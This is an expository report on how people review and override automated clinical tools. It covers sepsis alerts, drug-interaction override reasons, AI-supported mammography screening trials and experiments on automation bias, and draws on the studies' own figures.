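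The increase in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, plausibly resulted from treating more people. Flagged patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to start new antibiotics during their stay (81% against 72%). But new infections with drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with visible alerts, so the evidence on antibiotic harm is mixed.

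SCREEN tested a package that included a visible alert, a requirement to respond to it, staff training and regular reports to managers. The trial provides some evidence that such a package can save lives, but it cannot show whether requiring physicians to answer "yes" or "no" helped. Measuring that effect would require a trial in which all clinicians see the same alert but only some are asked to answer it.

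Smaller trials give mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in a Thai hospital, where a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a trial by Scott and colleagues, who switched on a visible alert for septic shock in random order. Early treatment rates were almost the same in the two groups (39.0% and 38.9%). In an earlier US trial with 1,123 ward patients, the main outcome also did not differ significantly.

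Pooled results are more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Because this figure averages across different alerts and response rules, hospitals cannot use it to choose which of them to copy.

### Different results in NHS hospitals

In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) compared deaths before and after three NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, each introduced a screening tool. The study was not randomised and included 607,980 patients with infections that can lead to sepsis. One of the tools was on paper.

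Mortality was lower afterwards in all three trusts. After adjustment for earlier trends and patient differences, only one trust had a clear overall reduction, with the odds of death falling by 14%. The other two had reductions among older patients but not younger ones. The trust with the clear reduction used an alert that included blood test results, which may have helped. Its mortality had also been rising beforehand, so something else may have changed at about the same time. The researchers found no similar fall in deaths among patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, whom a sepsis alert should not affect.

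Interviews with 22 staff also showed a problem with using response times to measure care. Staff at two sites said that heavy workloads sometimes delayed their response, and that they entered observations or treatments into the computer after completing them. A nurse might therefore give antibiotics on time but appear late in an audit. The same could happen with TREWS if a clinician examined a patient at once but clicked "confirm" hours later.

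### Remote nurses as a first filter

In Northern California, Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital operator, has nurses working remotely screen alerts so that ward staff do not have to sort through all of them. Its software flags patients on ordinary wards who are likely to deteriorate from any cause, including sepsis. The remote nurses review the flagged patients' records. If they think a patient needs attention, they call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and works with the doctor.

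Escobar and colleagues (2020, *New England Journal of Medicine*) evaluated the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals, comparing patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme. The hospitals did not adopt it in random order, and the study tested the software, remote nurses and rapid response teams together, so the benefit of the remote review alone is unknown.

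The time saved by a filter like this depends on how much longer a bedside assessment takes than a remote one. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts, of which 25 are true. Remote nurses dismiss 45 false alerts and one true alert, leaving 54 for the ward. At five minutes per record, the remote review takes 500 minutes. If a bedside assessment takes 15 minutes, the ward avoids 690 minutes of work, for a net saving of about three hours. If it takes ten, the ward avoids 460 minutes, and the filter adds 40 minutes to the total workload. The filter might still be worthwhile, because remote nurses can concentrate on alerts while ward staff continue caring for patients.

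The filter can also introduce mistakes. An emergency doctor said of TREWS, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see", and a nurse reading records from another building has a similar limitation. In the example, nobody at the bedside would learn of the one true case that the remote nurses dismissed. To find such mistakes, the hospital could send a random sample of dismissed alerts to the ward.

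A pharmacist can provide a second check while the alert still goes directly to the ward. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, in which the hospital combined a sepsis flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it is unclear how much the pharmacist contributed to the improvement.

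## Drug safety alerts that demand a reason

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, prescribing software compares the order with the patient's other medicines, recorded allergies and test results. If it finds a dangerous combination, an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the prescription, change it or override the alert, and many hospitals require the doctor to give a reason before overriding. As with the bail and immigration rules, staff usually have to give a reason only when they disagree with the software.

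Most drug alerts follow fixed rules. One might appear whenever a doctor orders a certain antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The software does not estimate the patient's risk of bleeding, so the alert is not a statistical prediction like a sepsis or child protection score. These alerts matter here because they provide the longest record of staff having to annotate a computer's warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the earliest with data from 2000. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate.

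### What doctors enter

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. On the wards, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Four in five alerts in the study warned of a duplicate drug, and some of these were plainly unhelpful, such as the several alerts a doctor could get for making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths.

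To override an alert, the doctor had to choose a reason from a menu, and a box then appeared for a typed explanation. For 43.3% of overrides, the choice was "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. For another 37.7%, it was "no overridden reason selected", a menu option that met the requirement without giving a reason. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, but 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

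Most of the overrides were still sound. Two pharmacists compared 307 of them with the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. They checked similar numbers of most alert types, so that figure gives rare types too much weight. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it gives about 87%, although this depends heavily on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Even at 87%, doctors would have made more than half a million inappropriate overrides in two and a half years. Allergy alerts had the worst results, with 35 of 74 overrides judged inappropriate. The recorded reasons would have given a safety team little help in finding inappropriate overrides.

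Stricter forms can reduce the number of overrides recorded without a reason. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that 13% of overrides at a hospital in Medina had no recorded reason, compared with 53% in an older study. The researchers attribute the difference to compulsory reporting. But staff may complete the form and still make a poor decision. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) examined 11,350 alerts of the most serious kind in Jeddah. Staff responded to all of them because the software required it, but many of the responses were inappropriate.

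The reasons are also meant to help pharmacists, who check orders after the doctor, but pharmacists often find them ambiguous, according to Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*. A pharmacist's check can still catch some errors. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, which works out to about one accepted change for every 40 overrides reviewed.

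### Promises to monitor the patient

Many doctors justify overriding an alert by promising to do something later. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked whether doctors kept these promises at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations and showed the mildest warnings without interrupting. For warnings in between, doctors had to select a reason to continue.

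The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, 496 in all. They judged 158 inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination put the patient at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. These prescribers may have been worse than average, but the hospitals had already removed many unhelpful alerts, so the prescribers had less excuse for ignoring the rest.

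The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which doctors chose 218 times. When the researchers considered an override appropriate, they checked the patient's record for evidence that the reason was true. For example, they counted a promise to monitor a patient on warfarin as kept if the doctor ordered a clotting test within three weeks.

| Reason given | Appropriate overrides checked | Supported by the record |
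|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

In the other 97 cases, doctors promised to monitor, but the researchers had already judged the override inappropriate. So only 43 of the 218 promises (about 20%) came with an acceptable prescription and led to the promised test. The form let doctors order tests while they were dealing with the alert. A hospital that wants the monitoring to happen could have the software order the test automatically when a doctor selects this reason, and let the doctor cancel it.

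*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) also found that promises were common. It examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 661 of 742 overrides (89%), the doctor promised to take a further step, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient.

Doctors sometimes monitor patients after overriding an alert even if they haven't promised to. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, followed 154 patients in Geneva after doctors overrode an alert about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The software offered only "continue" or "cancel", with nowhere to record a reason. Within a week, 92% of the patients on the geriatric ward and 81% on the orthopaedic ward had an electrocardiogram (ECG), the test for this problem. An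 earlier study that Simona and colleagues cite found a rate of 25%.

It is unclear how many of the Geneva tests resulted from the alert, because only five ECG orders named the heart-rhythm risk as the reason and the study had no comparison group without alerts. Doctors changed the treatment of only three patients, in each case after an ECG showed a dangerous result. Those changes may have been valuable for the three patients, but anyone counting only cancelled prescriptions would see so few changes as a failure.

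### Making overrides harder

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan makes doctors phone a pharmacist before they can override its most serious interaction alerts. The pharmacist gives them a daily password, which they must enter along with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a year of these alerts. After they merged repeated alerts for the same patient, doctor and pair of drugs, 170 remained. Doctors overrode 111 (65%) and cancelled the orders that triggered the other 59.

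Nearly all the recorded reasons were "others", so even doctors who had phoned a pharmacist left almost no useful explanation. The calls may have been more informative, but the hospital did not record what they discussed. In the patients' records, the researchers found no harm from the overridden combinations. This suggests many of the overrides were reasonable, although 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare but serious reaction.

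Two randomised trials in the United States give better evidence about what makes doctors change an order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert for doctors who ordered warfarin together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Some doctors had to respond to the alert, while others received a commercial alert that required no response. Requiring a response did not reduce use of the combination any more than the commercial alert did.

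The other trial tested a nearly "hard stop" alert, which blocked the order instead of just asking for a response. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues began testing it in August 2006 on nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). The alert concerned warfarin and an antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already the hospital's practice.

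The hard stop greatly reduced reordering. After 57% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. That difference amounts to about 85 fewer reorders across the 194 alerts. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

But the hard stop also delayed or prevented necessary treatment. Two patients received warfarin late, one received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. These were four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the hard stop. Their records showed no infection or clot that the late or missed treatment could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether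 it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

The trial measured what clinicians prescribed but did not establish how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the hard stop did more good than harm.

| Study | What a doctor had to do to continue | Alerts after which the order went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alsaidan and colleagues, Riyadh | Choose from a menu that included "no reason" | 95% |
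| Slight and colleagues, Boston area | Choose a coded reason | 60% |
| Nasuhara and colleagues, Hokkaido | Phone for a password and give a reason | 65% |
| Strom and Schinnar, Philadelphia | Phone the pharmacy or state one permitted reason | 43% |

The differences do not isolate the effect of the requirements, because the hospitals chose different alerts and counted them differently. Riyadh's figure includes a great many duplicate-drug warnings, while Hokkaido's covers only combinations that the drugs' official instructions warned against.

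### The time alerts take

None of these hospital studies measured how long doctors spent on each alert. Naeem and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors received about 56 alerts and spent 49 minutes on them, or about 52 seconds each. They do not say which kinds of alert the survey covered. Choosing the first item on a menu probably takes much less time than that.

If each of the 4.2 million overrides in Riyadh took five seconds, doctors spent about 5,900 hours on them over 31 months. A five-minute phone call for each would have taken more than 350,000 hours. At Hokkaido, five minutes for each of the 111 overrides would total a little over nine hours a year, though the true figure would be higher because the researchers merged repeated alerts. A demanding requirement is therefore practical only for rare alerts, and a hospital would want to reserve one for dangerous combinations anyway.

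### Angry comments and broken rules

Typed reasons can be much more useful than the entries in Riyadh suggest. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital network that included the practices Slight and colleagues studied, noticed that some override comments sounded angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then investigated whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts. They checked up to 50 comments on each of 120 alert rules against the patients' records and the rule's logic.

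Sixty-two of the alert rules malfunctioned, meaning that at least one alert appeared when the rule's conditions were not met. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the patient's record. Together, these 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules that produced an alert during the study, including those with too few comments to check.

One rule triggered a warning about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. Doctors complained that the warning appeared even when potassium was normal. The laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning that blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number, and the rule treated this as a low result. Fixing the rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule triggered alerts to prescribe a beta blocker, a common heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol,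 and one comment on that alert read, "you are stupid". The software had filed carvedilol under a different class of drug.

The tone of the comments was better than their number at identifying faulty rules. Of the 20 rules whose alerts most often drew a comment, only eight were faulty, fewer than the 12 expected from a random order. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of comments containing irritable words or punctuation, 16 were faulty. A machine learning classifier found 17, but took much more work to set up.

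Doctors in Boston did not have to leave a comment, so those who did probably had a point to make. In Riyadh, a text box appeared after every override, which may explain some of the meaningless entries. An optional box will produce fewer entries, but few enough for someone to read. Partners now emails all of the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts and highlights those that sound irritated.

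As with feedback on sepsis alerts, hospitals can't learn from comments about the cases the software missed, so they also need to check the rules directly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify the list of medicines a patient takes at home. The reminder interrupted doctors who opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check.

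### Fewer and better alerts

Switching off every alert that doctors usually override would be risky, because an alert they override nine times in ten may still prevent a serious mistake the tenth time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing with alerts.

Hospitals can remove some alerts with little loss. In Geneva, nearly half of the heart-rhythm alerts appeared only because the software counted drugs that patients were to take "as needed". Simona and colleagues suggest ignoring these drugs unless the patient has received them in the past 24 hours. In Jeddah, Naeem and colleagues proposed refining 14 alerts and switching off four, which they estimated would reduce the total number of alerts by 32%. They found that the software treated saline as a cause of allergy because patients'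 allergy lists included it in a mixture with an antibiotic.

Newer systems use machine learning to look for prescriptions that seem unusual for the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested one called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard raised an alert for 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. That rate is far higher than those in Riyadh or Medina, but some of the accepted recommendations only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which doesn't necessarily make the prescription safer.

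*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a similar system, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. This last figure is probably a rate per alert, since the MedGuard study reports that doctors changed the prescription after 43% of MedAware's alerts.

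If so, doctors could save time but miss prescriptions that need changing. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed 5% of the prescriptions, making 500 changes. The new system produces 100 alerts and doctors change 40%, making 40 changes. At ten seconds per alert, the time falls from about 28 hours to 17 minutes, but 460 fewer prescriptions change. The time saved would be worth it if most of the lost changes were trivial, but not if many would have prevented harm.

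The new system may also catch errors that the old rules miss. At two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Before switching off its old rules, a hospital could run both systems for a few months and have pharmacists judge which of the resulting changes prevented harm. The pharmacists would not be told which system had raised each alert.

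## Breast screening where the AI score sets the amount of human reading

European breast screening programmes usually use double reading, in which two specialists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. About five or six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so specialists spend nearly all of their reading time on healthy women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second reader looks at about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found.

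In southern Sweden the second reader of a mammogram can see what the first one decided, while in Germany the two work independently. Radiologists decide difficult cases together at a consensus meeting. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers have tested whether software can pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened to the other half:

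1. A commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The system labelled roughly the top 1% "extra high risk".
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but first read the images without any AI marks on them.
4. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
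5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The AI score determined how many radiologists read each exam, but the radiologists made every final decision. They were instructed to recall extra-high-risk women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They often used that exception, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group.

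### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity and specificity here describe the whole screening process, including the radiologists.

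| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the trial showed this.

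The rise in sensitivity is significant, but it needs careful reading. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from cancers that would not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding these early helps a woman if the cancer would have grown, but harms her if it would never have caused problems. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. These are good signs, but the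 next screening rounds will provide a better test.

MASAI's 29% increase in cancers found is also larger than most other studies have found. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings and found almost no difference in detection or recalls between AI-supported and ordinary double reading. Some of those studies applied AI to old mammograms, which can understate what a tool finds because nobody investigated the women whom only the AI would have flagged.

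### How the researchers counted the workload

The interim analysis by Lång and colleagues covered the first 80,000 women. It reported 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a cut of 44.3%. (The figure for the whole trial was 44.2%.) The researchers counted readings, including those at consensus meetings, and did not measure time. The interim total for the AI group works out exactly if each consensus meeting counts as two readings:

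36,815 + (2,875 × 2) + (306 × 2) + (1,584 × 2) = 46,345

The first term covers mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and the second covers those with a score of 10. The third covers mammograms that the software failed to score, which went to two readers as usual, and the last covers the consensus meetings.

Lång and colleagues estimated that at 50 mammograms an hour, the cut would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading. The share of time saved may be below 44%, because the readings removed were of lower-risk images, which are probably quicker to read. Radiologists also have other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that halving the readings in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds.

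Some designs also create new work. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Human readings fell by half, but cases needing arbitration by a pair of readers rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% time saving, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. The same assumption applied to their published counts gives a saving of about a third.

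The Swedish interim data show why it makes sense to match the amount of human reading to the AI score. The last column assumes 50 readings an hour and leaves out consensus meetings.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 33 minutes |

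The trial kept the second reader for the 7% of women who had 85% of the cancers. With AI, reading time across all women in the trial, including consensus meetings, comes to about 3.8 hours per cancer found, compared with 8.2 hours without it.

A rule like this depends on the scores staying stable. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but in the trial only 7.2% received a 10. If a new X-ray machine or a software update shifted the scores, the amount of human reading would change without anyone deciding to change it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live test of Google's system at 12 NHS sites, where the scores shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

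### Prompts that appear only when the tool disagrees

The German PRAIM study kept both readers and used AI to prompt a second look. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also identified a small group as highly suspicious, but showed this only if the radiologist judged the mammogram normal. A prompt then appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the suggestion.

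| Step | Mammograms | Share of the 260,739 in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist judged it normal, so the prompt appeared | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman recalled after an accepted prompt | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 0.08% |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, and about one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Showing prompts only after a disagreement spared radiologists more than 1,700 interruptions that would have given them no new information. Reading the mammograms with prompts took little time. The median reading time for a highly suspicious mammogram was 99 seconds, so if that was typical, the 2,233 mammograms with prompts took about 61 hours to read, or 18 minutes per cancer diagnosed.

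Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist read the same images independently and could have caught some of them. No one yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts, but the researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose, one mammogram at a time, whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for difficult images. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases.

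The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, and the correction reversed the recall result. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4). After adjustment for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the images, they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so finding harmless cancers is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but a randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction. Vara employed some of the researchers.

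### How much does each human reading add?

Neither study had a group in which AI decided alone, so their results don't show how much each human reading contributes. MASAI also removed most second readings, showed radiologists the score and marked suspicious areas, all at the same time. The marks or closer attention to high scores could explain the extra cancers detected, and a group with AI support and two readers for everyone might have found even more.

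The interim figures give a partial picture. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers and avoided 259 recalls. If the system had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 2,875 women, whereas radiologists recalled 416 of them. Human reading therefore prevented many needless recalls, but it may have missed cancers among the other 2,459 women. A breakdown of interval cancers by score could help to show how many.

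Another Swedish study came closer to testing AI alone. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system judge the same mammograms. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 104% as many. But the AI worked alone only in the first reading. The mammograms it selected still went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decided whom to recall.

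In a newer Spanish study, radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that they read about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women recalled rose by almost as much, from 4.8% to 5.5%. In November 2026 the NHS began inviting women to a trial that will include nearly 700,000 over three years. It will test whether one specialist with AI is enough for most mammograms. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that a specialist will still see every scan, so the trial will not test AI alone.

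### Automation bias among the readers

MASAI's designers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them look harder. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate did not rise. That is reasonable evidence that radiologists were not following wrong high scores. But the false positive rate is a poor measure of the opposite error, in which a radiologist glances at a low-scoring mammogram and misses a cancer. The later interval cancer results are reassuring on this point, though they cannot rule out a modest increase. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely too much on AI as they grow used to it.

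In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a normal tag nor a suspicion rating. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, so they had not stopped looking. They may have been saving time sensibly or paying too little attention, and reading times from ordinary practice cannot show which. Laboratory studies can test this by giving readers deliberately wrong scores.

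The London study found the opposite problem. The Google system flagged about a third of the cancers that had later appeared between screenings or at the next one, but the pairs of readers who arbitrated rejected most of these flags. Arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and 117 correct recalls, 93 of which the AI had recommended. With about 33 false alarms removed for each correct recall, arbitration was worthwhile unless missing one of these cancers did more than 33 times as much harm as a needless recall. Some of the rejected AI recommendations were right only by luck, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known.

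### Why screening suits this kind of review

Radiologists in these programmes are specialists who make the same judgement thousands of times a year. Of the 16 in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience, and no one with less than two years' experience was allowed to read alone. The software also analyses the same images that the radiologist reads, so the radiologist can check an area it marks as suspicious within seconds. A child protection worker who sees a score of 16 has no comparable way to check it. Radiologists do have some information that the software lacks, such as whether a woman has reported a lump, and such symptoms accounted for 169 of the recalls in MASAI's AI group.

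Outcomes are also easier to establish than in courts or child protection. A biopsy can confirm or rule out cancer in women whom radiologists recall, and a cancer registry shows which of the women they cleared were later diagnosed. This greatly reduces the selective labels problem, though a slow-growing cancer in a woman they cleared can go undetected for years.

Swedish screening also already included two readings of every mammogram, so AI could remove one. Most police forces and child protection agencies have no routine second review. They could use a score to decide which cases should get one, but that would add work, and they would have much poorer information about outcomes for judging whether the extra review was worthwhile.

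## Experiments on how review and feedback are designed

Experimenters can change the tool, the review rule, the form or the training one at a time. Hospitals and agencies usually introduce them together, so their results rarely show what each contributed. Experimenters can also decide in advance which predictions will be wrong and count how many of those errors reviewers catch. The tasks are usually short and artificial, however.

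### Judging before seeing the prediction

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* explains that staff see the tool's assessment first, then press one of two buttons to validate or modify it. They never record an independent judgement. They agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although its precision is only 18%. Much of that agreement may still be sound, because precision measures only how often the tool is right about the inmates it flags. But staff who see the tool's answer first may stay close to it, which blind review is meant to prevent.

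In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and swap it for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to get it.

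| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think | 57% | 27% |

The thinking designs more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the participants must have lost something on the other meals. The averages allow a rough estimate of their accuracy when the AI was right:

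shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 72%

thinking designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67%

The thinking designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right, so they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The 21% threshold is only a rough estimate because the five-point loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the earlier example in which review did harm once the tool improved.

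Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three thinking designs, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a simple delay. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that chose a review screen based on staff preference might choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

A more recent experiment with physicians gave less encouraging results for judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, physicians who judged first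 scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians, so the 13-point difference could easily be imprecise. The last block was also unusual, because the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw on the screen. A first judgement gives little protection if misleading evidence has already made it wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that blind review will improve decisions.

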